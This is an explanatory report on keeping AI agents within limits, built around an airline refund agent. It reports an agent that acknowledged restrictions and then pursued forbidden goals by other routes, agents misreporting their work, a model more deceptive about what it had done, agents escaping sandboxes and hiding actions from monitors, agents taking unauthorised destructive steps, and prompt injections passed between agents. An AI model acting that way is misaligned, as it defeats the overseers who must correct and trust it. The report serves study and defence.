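Li and colleagues built ControlBench to test whether an agent obeys restrictions. The benchmark contains 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories of harm, which include gathering information about internal systems, maintaining unauthorised access and evading restrictions. Each task has an objective, a restriction, a forbidden behaviour and a criterion for judging the result. For example, an agent might have to find out why a server is slow without looking for stored passwords. The agent fails if it completes the forbidden behaviour or makes material progress towards it.

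Li and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The agent could run commands, edit files and use the web, and its workspace contained fake passwords and keys. The researchers also tested it with two sets of add-ons, called skills. SafeSkills are publicly available skills meant to help an agent avoid unsafe operations, and AutoSkills choose which skills to apply during a task.

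| | No added safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering internal information | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Maintaining unauthorised access | 75% | 71% | 72% |

These figures are the shares of tasks in which the agent failed to yield. In many of these, the agent acknowledged the restriction, then described the task differently or moved to steps that looked safer but served the same goal. When the safeguards blocked one operation, it might look for another way to reach that goal. In the hypothetical server task, the agent could promise not to look for passwords and then list every folder likely to contain them. A reviewer who read only its messages would probably have judged it more obedient than it was.

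Li and colleagues generated the tasks with techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, such as role-play, making a harmful request look harmless and splitting it into steps, and then selected tasks with a meaningful conflict. An agent that fails such a task may have been fooled into helping with something harmful, which is different from carrying on after a clear order to stop. The 63% figure therefore does not mean that GPT-5.2 would ignore 63% of an airline's stop orders.

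The benchmark does not separate these failures well. The restriction is part of the agent's task description and does not always come from a supervisor with greater authority while the agent works. The main results are broken down by type of harm, so they include no separate failure rate for stop orders. Li and colleagues also did not run the same tasks without the restrictions, so the results do not show how much difference the restrictions made.

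GPT-5.2's measured failure rate depends heavily on the benchmark. On IH-Benchmark, the model broke the higher-priority instruction in about 10% of conflicts. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, scaffolding and scoring, so it is impossible to tell which of these explains the gap between 10% and the 63% on ControlBench. ControlBench's longer tasks may expose failures that a single request would not, and its adversarial design probably also raises the rate.

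The evidence on the safeguards is also limited. The agent had 900 seconds and up to eight retries per task without them, but 600 seconds and five retries with them, so some of the small improvement may come from having less time to misbehave. Chance alone could also produce a gap of about 4.5 points between two independent sets of 900 runs. Neither set of skills included a stop signal that the agent could not get around, so the experiment tested additional guidance rather than an enforced limit.

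ControlBench shows that, with or without the added skills, this agent often made progress towards a forbidden goal on tasks designed to lead it there.

### Fewer violations in ordinary tasks

Newer models generally follow rules better when nobody is trying to trick them. Rabanser and colleagues found that violation rates fell in customer-service tasks, and *The Instruction Gap* (2026) reported between 660 and 1,330 violations per model, with GPT-5 having the fewest. Even in IH-Benchmark, which tests models with deliberately conflicting instructions, GPT 5.4 broke the system prompt's rules in 1.7% of tests, compared with 9.2% for GPT 5.2.

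These gains make instructions a reasonable way to set an agent's tone or tell it which questions to pass to a person. They are less reassuring when breaking a rule would have serious consequences, partly because a better model may receive longer lists of rules and work unsupervised for longer. The anti-bias instructions in the hiring tests also showed that a rule can appear to work in a simple test but fail when the prompt contains realistic details. If customers challenged the airline's rules 1,000 times a day, a 1.7% failure rate would still mean 17 violations a day.

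## Limits enforced outside the model

An enforced limit is a constraint that software or people outside the model apply, so it holds whatever the model writes. If the airline's payment software blocks every refund above $200, a customer who talks the agent into promising her $500 will not receive the money. But the ruling against Air Canada suggests that the airline may still have to honour the promise.

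Suppose the agent proposes to pay $180 to a customer whose flight arrived three hours late. The airline could handle this proposal in six layers:

1. The agent's tools and credentials determine whether it can request a refund at all.
2. A rule check in code compares the request with written limits.
3. A classifier estimates whether the request looks like a violation.
4. A member of staff approves or rejects it.
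5. The payment system carries it out in a way that staff can undo.
6. A log records the request and what each layer did with it.

### Tools and credentials

An agent acts through its tools and the credentials those tools use, such as passwords and access keys. The airline could give its agent a tool that refunds only the booking the customer has logged in to, rather than a general tool for editing the payments database. Because the software fills in the booking reference, the model cannot refund a stranger's booking, even if it misreads the reference.

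A narrow tool prevents an agent from doing anything the tool cannot do, unless the agent has another route to the same result. Agents often have one. A tool that runs commands can do almost anything its account permits, and OpenAI's agents used a service for installing software as a message board. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner of the security company Pillar Security mentions seven case studies of escapes from sandboxes, the restricted environments where popular coding tools run their agents. The weak point was how the agents interacted with trusted software outside the sandbox.

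Narrow permissions also do not guarantee that an agent will keep to its task. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked without leaving the workspace they had been given. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another approach when someone denies a permission request. If the airline blocks a refund, it should therefore check whether the agent can still send the customer a voucher.

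### A rule check in code

The $200 cap takes one line of code, and it stops any larger refund that passes through it. It assumes that every refund does pass through it and that the amount is in dollars. As in the earlier example of split refunds, five refunds of $200 would also pass, for a total of $1,000. To prevent this, the software can keep a running total and approve a request only if

refunds to this customer in the past 30 days + new refund ≤ $200

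It has to check and update the total in a single operation, because two requests that arrive together could otherwise both pass. Under the new rule, a customer with two genuine delays in a month may need staff to approve the second refund. The rule limits the loss per customer, but not the airline's total loss. If 1,000 customers a day each received the maximum, the airline would pay out $200,000 a day. A daily budget would limit the total loss too.

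Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result even when there are no amounts to total. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor, an approved recipient.

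To catch this, the researchers' monitor tracks which data went into each file and checks that against the user's restriction. It detected 69 of 80 such violations in scripted tests, but only 16 without its record of earlier steps. The researchers also let the monitor block actions by two small open models. One model carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 attacked runs without the monitor and in 6 with it, while its completion of ordinary tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. These results depend on complete records. When some records were missing and the monitor blocked every action it could not assess, completion of ordinary tasks fell to 77%.

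Like a required format, the refund caps do not ensure truth or fairness, but code can partly address both. It can look up the arrival time and refuse a delay refund for a flight that landed on time. It can also replace the agent's judgement with a fixed rate, such as $60 per hour of delay, so that equal delays earn equal refunds. The agent could still treat customers unequally by discouraging some from claiming.

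### An automated classifier

Some limits are hard to turn into code. For example, an airline may want to refuse refunds when a customer's story does not make sense. A classifier, often another language model, can estimate whether an action breaks such a limit. The classifier can be wrong about any single action, and its usefulness depends heavily on how rare violations are.

Suppose the agent takes a million actions and 1 in 10,000 breaks a limit, so there are 100 violations and 999,900 legitimate actions. A classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate actions will raise

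100 × 0.95 + 999,900 × 0.01 = 95 + 9,999 ≈ 10,100 alarms

Only 95 of these are real, and 5 violations raise no alarm. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps, but it has to fall a long way:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

If the software blocks every flagged action, at the 1% rate it stops about 105 legitimate actions for each violation. If each wrongly blocked action costs the airline $5 in staff time, the false alarms cost about $50,000. Stopping 95 violations is worth that only if a violation costs more than about $530 on average. A classifier that flags strangers gaining access to bookings might meet that threshold, but one that flags undeserved refunds of up to $200 would not.

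The airline could send the alarms to staff instead. At one minute each, they would take about 168 hours to review. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time, so reviewers would struggle to keep reading carefully.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem, because tests usually contain a far higher share of violations than real use. In Hossain and colleagues' scripted tests, 95.5% of the monitor's alarms were correct, but half of the cases were violations. The monitor flagged 5 of the 120 legitimate cases, or about 4%. If its error rates stayed the same and one action in 10,000 were a violation, only about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct.

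Real classifiers may also miss more than 5% of violations. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a model that sorted 120 tools by consequences such as spending money or deleting data. In simulated bans on one category at a time, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rates might be lower for a typical set.

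Checking fewer actions can improve the ratio. If only 10,000 of the million actions move money or cancel something, and these include all 100 violations, the original classifier raises 99 false alarms instead of 9,999, and about half of its alarms are real.

### Human approval

An approval step guarantees that the software will not carry out certain kinds of action until someone clicks "approve", but that person may not understand what the action will do.

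Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions. Four groups of 20 people received different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
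| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information seems to help, though the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They probably did better than they would at work, because half the requests were unsafe and they had only 12 to consider. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

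Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, spending about 8 seconds on each decision. Another group reviewed only the 10 actions that a model had flagged. Those 10 included all seven that overreached, but the group blocked only 53.9% of the seven.

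A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This should have reduced hasty decisions, but people chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third of the group that had to approve each action by hand also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Nothing real was at stake, so people might be more careful with their own files.

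Approval prompts in real products often encourage haste. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code is in that file. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

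According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that letting its coding agent act without approval inside a sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts would leave people more time for each one, but the sandbox helps only if it is set up correctly.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have found the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign. They were often highly confident even when they missed the faults. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's steps. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

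### Undoing and recording actions

The airline can make the $180 refund reversible by holding the money for 24 hours before sending it. When changing a booking, its software can reserve the new seat before releasing the old one, so the customer still has a seat if the change fails halfway. These measures let staff restore the earlier state if they notice the mistake in time and its effects have not spread. The measures cannot take back a false answer that a customer has already acted on. The delay also makes honest customers wait for their refunds.

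A log lets staff find out what an agent did, though it does not prevent anything. Software outside the model has to write the log, because agents often misreport their own work. Hossain and colleagues' recorder, for example, stores each tool call and its effects without relying on the agent's description. Karliner recommends that logs show what the agent attempted, as well as what the software allowed and blocked. A log showing forty blocked requests for $500 refunds would alert the airline to a problem before it lost any money.

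Someone also has to read the log soon enough. OpenAI documented its agent's Medicare breach only weeks later, in a review of past activity. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to assess what an agent is doing while it runs.

The layers differ in which of the three harms they can reach:

| Layer | False statements | Biased decisions | Unintended consequences |
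|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and credentials | Have little effect | Can hide a customer's name, but not every proxy | Rule out actions the agent has no means of taking |
| Rule check | Catches claims that contradict a record | Prevents unequal amounts if it applies a fixed tariff | Prevents whatever the written rules cover |
| Classifier | Catches some | Misses patterns if it judges one decision at a time | Catches some |
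| Human approval | Catches some, if the reviewer checks the records | Misses patterns for the same reason | Catches some, if the prompt shows the effects |
| Undo | Allows a correction, which may come too late | Allows repayment once staff find the pattern | Reverses effects that have not spread |
| Log | Helps staff find them afterwards | Helps staff compare groups of customers | Helps staff trace the cause |

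Unintended consequences are the easiest of the three to prevent, because they often result from an action that software can intercept. To address bias, the airline must either remove the agent's discretion or look for patterns in the log after the decisions have taken effect.

### Separating instructions from data

Most of these layers check an action after the agent has proposed it. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead prevents text from outside sources from adding actions to the agent's plan. Suppose a customer writes, "Move my flight to the date in my travel agent's email", and the email contains a hidden instruction to pay a refund to a stranger. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

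1. A "privileged" model reads the customer's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that opens the email, extracts a date, looks for flights and changes the booking.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs this program.
3. When the program needs the date, the interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model returns a date.
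4. The interpreter labels the date with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the airline's rules. One rule might forbid payments to an account number that came from an email.

The hidden instruction cannot add a refund because the program has no step for one, and the model that wrote the program never read the email. This holds however persuasive the instruction is, as long as the interpreter works correctly.

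The email could still make the quarantined model return the wrong date, and the program would then book the wrong flight. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, found a similar weakness. Extra checks could not reliably distinguish fake cookie banners from real ones without making the agents less useful. CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, so the separation would not stop a customer from asking for an undeserved refund herself, and the airline would still need its caps.

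*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs tasks about as well as an unprotected agent, but later tests found larger losses in task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others, with and without CaMeL on each agent. They measured task success on 112 industrial maintenance tasks and attack success on a separate benchmark with 949 attacked tasks per model. They used no rules about labels, so the results cover only the separation of instructions from data.

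| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attacks successful without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 lost about 5 points, which could be chance in a test of this size, but the other models lost between 17 and 44. Most failures happened because the program commits the agent to its steps before the agent has seen any data. If the email says the customer also needs a wheelchair, an ordinary agent can add a request for one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it.

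GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark even without CaMeL. This is only weak evidence that the best models no longer need CaMeL, because the attacks do not adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the way agents pass text to each other. In one, an agent read a website with a hidden instruction, and the system copied the text into a message to a second agent, which treated it as coming from its user and obeyed it. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded. On the ordinary tasks in the attack benchmark, GPT-5.5 completed 86.6% without protection, 73.2% with CaMeL, and 66.0% with both CaMeL and the fix. The interpreter can still treat a value as trusted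 when untrusted data helped determine it.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports a larger loss of usefulness. An adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Adapting CaMeL to the test may have put it at a disadvantage.

CaMeL also checks its rules one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds software that checks the whole program before it runs. The airline could require that no path through the program releases a seat before reserving another. If a program fails the check, the software shows the model a path that breaks the rule, and the model tries to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

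### What developers do

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. Each described how their team had tried to reduce one risk. The developers mentioned these measures, among others:

| Measure | Developers |
|---|---|
| Fixing steps, responses or output formats in advance | 15 |
| Validating the agent's actions or results | 14 |
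| Filtering the data that enters or leaves | 11 |
| Controlling access to data and tools | 9 |
| Limiting which tools the agent has and how it uses them | 8 |
| Requiring people to confirm or revise actions | 7 |
| Giving the agent easier or narrower goals | 5 |
| Stopping actions that take too long | 3 |

Some developers also made actions reversible, which the study includes under tool limits and does not count separately. One had designed an agent's actions so that "whatever the agent does can be undone", but this developer and another acknowledged that not every action is reversible. Each developer discussed only one risk, so these counts do not show how common the measures are. For example, three developers mentioned timeouts, but the other 32 teams may have used them too. All the developers worked at one company and had experience of reducing risks, so other teams may do less.

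Seventeen of the 35 worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many validators and filters use a language model, which one developer called "another point of failure". Developers often write an agent's permissions into its prompt, where they are instructions rather than enforced limits. Ten said they lacked good ways to assess the risks, so they struggled to tell which controls they needed and whether those were enough.

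### What tighter limits cost

Tighter limits remove some of the discretion that made the agent useful. A tariff of $60 per hour prevents unequal refunds, but it also prevents the agent from offering more to a customer who missed a funeral. Twelve of the developers described a trade-off between reducing risks and the agent's performance. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that enforcing permissions outside the model reduced task success by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

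A reasonable reply is that many tasks need little discretion. When a customer wants to change a flight, the airline needs a language model to understand "Could I go in the morning instead?", but fixed software can then list the morning flights, let the customer choose, reserve the new seat and release the old one. One of the developers replaced a keyword search with an agent to make the search more adaptable, but found the results harder to repeat and now uses a predefined workflow. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents whose consequential actions needed approval completed all 97 ordinary tasks, with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. The approvers were simulated, so the test does not show how much the prompts would annoy or tire real people.

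An agent can also have wide discretion over some actions and very little over others. Karliner suggests that an agent could freely read financial records and propose corrections, but need separate authorisation to issue a payment. The airline's agent could likewise investigate a complaint however it chose, while the tariff determined the refund.

Fixed steps work only for requests the airline foresaw. A passenger whose connection is with another airline and whose dog is already on the first plane probably needs someone who can improvise. But if fixed steps can handle 900 of the airline's 1,000 daily requests, giving the agent wide discretion would save staff at most the other 100. The airline is also least likely to have written the right rules for these unusual cases.

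## How central the problem is

An airline that caps refunds, pays a fixed tariff for delays and sends unusual cases to its staff has a manageable problem. People who call controllability a central open problem make a larger claim, which is that companies in general rely on agents before anyone can show that the limits on them will hold. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies are giving agents wider permissions and supervising them less.
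2. Neither training nor testing can rule out that an agent will break a limit.
3. Limits enforced outside the model prevent only part of the harm.
4. Companies are therefore deploying agents without good evidence that the limits will hold.

### How well the argument holds up

The evidence that agents are being given wider permissions consists mostly of examples. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) wrote that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that could make purchases on their own. By September 2026, Meta's Muse was accepting offers for a seller's goods and giving out his address. Training, however, has become more restricted at one leading developer, OpenAI, whose *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most advanced models with no live internet access.

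The premise about training and testing is the best supported, but it is also true of human clerks and nearly all software. The problem's importance depends on whether testers can show that violations are rare enough for the job. That is probably feasible for a refund agent, but not for a target of one violation in a billion. Developers do not claim to have solved this through training. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

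Enforced limits do little about false statements and biased judgements, so the third premise is sound for those. It is weaker for harmful actions, which software can intercept and which would probably cause the worst outcomes. But the enforcing software can also have flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

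The conclusion therefore holds only for some deployments. A company needs little assurance to deploy an agent that drafts replies for a clerk. Some companies probably deploy agents without knowing how much assurance they have, since ten of the IBM developers interviewed lacked good ways to assess the risks. Developers of the most advanced models have sometimes waited, as when OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had slowed the scaling of its models because its safeguards had to stay ahead of the risks.

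Users also worry about unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which it was the most common concern about AI. However, the category included inaccurate answers and the work of checking them, so it measures worry about average quality as well as control.

### Control as a goal of its own

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should pursue controllability as an objective alongside alignment. They list five properties that a controllable system needs. If the airline's supervisor orders a halt to all booking changes, these would mean:

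- **Authority:** the order outranks anything a customer asks for.
- **Interruptibility:** the agent stops in time and does not continue through another tool or another agent.
- **Runtime enforceability:** software blocks the changes, whatever the agent's training has taught it to do.
- **Persistence:** the halt still applies after a long conversation or a hidden instruction in an email.
- **Auditability:** staff can find out later who ordered the halt and what the agent did next.

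Their argument is strongest against the view that existing filters already provide control. A filter that judges one action at a time may block a booking change without stopping the agent from trying to make it another way. Software that records "booking changes suspended" could block every route it covers until a supervisor lifts the order.

Li and colleagues describe this as a design target and have not built a complete version, so their experiments show a gap but not that the design would close it. They also accept that tighter control could make agents less useful and introduce new ways to fail. Several of the five properties belong mainly to the software around the model, so improving them looks like ordinary engineering that a company could do without solving alignment.

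### Stopping short of full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, would rule out one kind of agent altogether. They sort systems into five levels according to what the model determines:

| Level | What the model determines |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details |
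| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

They drew on research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports to list benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Many risks increased with autonomy, as did benefits such as efficiency. At the highest level of autonomy, they found many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. An agent with a fixed set of tools can use only functions that a developer wrote, but one that writes and runs its own code may act in ways that no developer considered.

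This method identifies risks without measuring how often they cause harm. The proposed ban is also hard to define. Mitchell and colleagues would apply it to agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents already write and run code, often inside a sandbox, so whether the ban covers them depends on whether the sandbox holds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though OpenAI meant to confine them. Enforcing the ban would therefore require evidence about whether an agent's limits hold, and that evidence is missing now.

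Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) set a different limit on autonomy in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They define a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. Their position would allow a coding agent that only fixes the bug it was given, however much code it wrote. They reject a time limit on their position because some of their arguments, such as the danger of an AI system replacing its assigned goal with a harmful one, do not depend on the current state of the technology.

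Both groups accept agents that have less autonomy and remain under human control. Their proposals could prevent some of the worst failures, but the airline would still have to keep its refund agent within limits.

### Ordinary engineering and institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They expect people to control AI partly through methods that do not depend on a model's values, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restricted permissions. Companies also have a commercial incentive to avoid agents they cannot control, which regulation can strengthen.

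Several events fit this account. Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's answer, Replit separated development work from live data, and Meta promised a clearer permission prompt. Ordinary security practice also worked, though slowly, when OpenAI had agents test its defences and found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. After OpenAI disclosed the flaw, Brotli's developers released updated versions. According to The Straits Times, they had fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security problem, but had not released a new version.

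Narayanan and Kapoor also measured agents' reliability with Rabanser and others. The researchers suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production, and report and analyse incidents as safety-critical industries do. They warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on AI agents, because people cannot interpret the agents' decisions and the agents act with unprecedented speed and scale. These are the standard remedies in economics and law for the problems that arise when one person delegates work to another who knows more and may have different interests. An airline can deter a clerk from giving away refunds by threatening dismissal, but that threat has no obvious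 equivalent for a model.

Companies, however, still respond to incentives, and a tribunal can make the airline pay even though nobody can fine or sue the model. Kolt himself proposes liability as one basis for governing agents, along with new technical and legal infrastructure. His disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore largely about whether institutions can adapt in time. Small, visible failures give institutions a chance to learn, but the warning may come months late, as it did after the Medicare breach.

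### Waiting for better models

Others expect more capable models to close the gap. Violation rates have fallen in customer-service tests, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in a benchmark where GPT-4.1 often failed. The argument is hard to dispute for a model that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such a model is also perfectly consistent and can correctly express complete confidence every time.

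Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy and will probably remain so, because researchers keep designing harder tests. Until then, two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether their failures are predictable. They may concede too much, since perfect accuracy implies control only if the test also scores whether the model obeys limits such as the identity check.

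A newer model can also be worse at staying within limits. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on why OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. This is only one model, and OpenAI found the problem before release, but its customers could not have assumed that an upgrade would be safer.

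Even a steady improvement may not reduce the total number of violations, which is

violations = runs × violation rate

If the rate halves while use quadruples, violations double. The cost also depends on what each violation can do, as these invented figures for the airline show:

| | Runs a day | Violation rate | Violations a day | Average cost | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | $50 | $500 |
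| Rate halves, use quadruples | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 | $50 | $1,000 |
| Rate falls by 90%, use quadruples | 4,000 | 0.1% | 4 | $50 | $200 |
| The same, with wider permissions | 4,000 | 0.1% | 4 | $500 | $2,000 |

Improvements in models can reduce violations faster than growing use adds them. On IH-Benchmark, GPT 5.4 broke the system prompt's rules less than a fifth as often as GPT 5.2. If the violation rate in real use fell as much, the total number of violations would drop unless use grew more than fivefold.

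A service can also improve while its total number of violations rises. When the rate halves and use quadruples, each customer faces half the risk and four times as many are served. That is a good trade if the airline can compensate the 20 people affected, but a worse one if a single violation could do irreparable damage. Suppose each run has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing such damage. A million runs then have about a 10% chance of causing it at least once, while four million runs at half the rate have about an 18% chance.

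### Who gives the orders

One view is that developers should care more about an agent's values than its obedience, because a perfectly controllable agent would obey anyone who could command it, including someone who stole its supervisor's password. If an airline told such an agent to hide customers' refund rights, it would hide them every time, whereas an agent with good values would refuse.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger control raises the question of who may interrupt or override a system. Their framework requires a hierarchy of authority, which can give the wrong person the most control.

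Relying on an agent's values also has a weakness, because nobody can yet verify that training has produced the right ones. If an agent overrides its operator whenever it judges the operator to be wrong, its safety depends entirely on its judgement. A few of the agents that opposed the attack on Hugging Face, for example, took destructive steps that nobody had authorised.

The conflict is much smaller for stop orders than for other commands. A developer could train an agent to refuse harmful tasks but always obey an order to stop. A thief with the supervisor's password could then halt the airline's refunds, which would be a nuisance, but could not use the agent to cheat customers as long as it kept refusing harmful tasks. Stopping can also do harm, as the half-finished rebooking showed, so the airline would still need a safe way to halt the agent. Consumer law also restrains the airline, whatever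 its agent is willing to do.

### From ordinary failures to catastrophe

None of the incidents described so far was a catastrophe. The concern is that the same kinds of failure could cause one if many copies of a model shared a flaw, took irreversible actions and had access to critical systems.

Shared flaws make the worst case worse without changing the average number of failures. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any week. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents will fail in a typical week, and more than 30 would be extremely unlikely. If all the agents use one model and fail only when the same flaw is triggered, none fail in 99 weeks out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the remaining week. The average is still 10 a week, but technicians who can repair 10 systems a week may be unable to repair 1,000 at once.

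Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Companies give the same model different instructions, tools and data, so one trigger might not affect every agent, but a faulty model update could reach many customers at once. Conventional software already has this weakness, as when the Brotli flaw affected systems using Node.js, Bun and Envoy, which are separate products.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the danger in critical systems with a false alarm, which they date to 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The incident supports keeping people in control of such decisions. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in conventional safeguards, because independent systems and human checks worked. It does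 not show how AI agents would behave in that role.

| Step towards catastrophe | What has happened or been tested | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Copies fail together | About 700 OpenAI agents joined one attack | One flaw disables agents at many companies at once |
| Nobody can undo the actions | Agents have deleted individual users' files and data | The losses are too large for society to recover from |
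| Agents reach critical systems | Agents have entered a company's production servers and a government statistics portal | Agents disrupt power, weapons or other vital systems on a large scale |
| Safeguards fail together | OpenAI's agents got past isolation while some monitoring was off | Every safeguard fails during a fast-moving emergency |

Adewumi and colleagues go further and describe an existential threat, in which an AI system changes its goal to one that harms humanity. They cite tests in which advanced models modified their goals. These tests make such a change of goal more credible, but they do not establish that a model could then threaten humanity's existence.

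Multiplying rough guesses for each step does not give the overall probability, because an attacker, or an agent trying to avoid being stopped, might cause several steps together. The evidence justifies keeping agents away from systems where one failure would be intolerable, but it does not show that catastrophe is likely.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these concerns into legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

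Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use. Neither article sets a maximum violation rate, so companies need technical standards to determine what is sufficient.

Those standards are late, and the EU has postponed the duties. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains the new timetable under an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026:

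| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit checks, education and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

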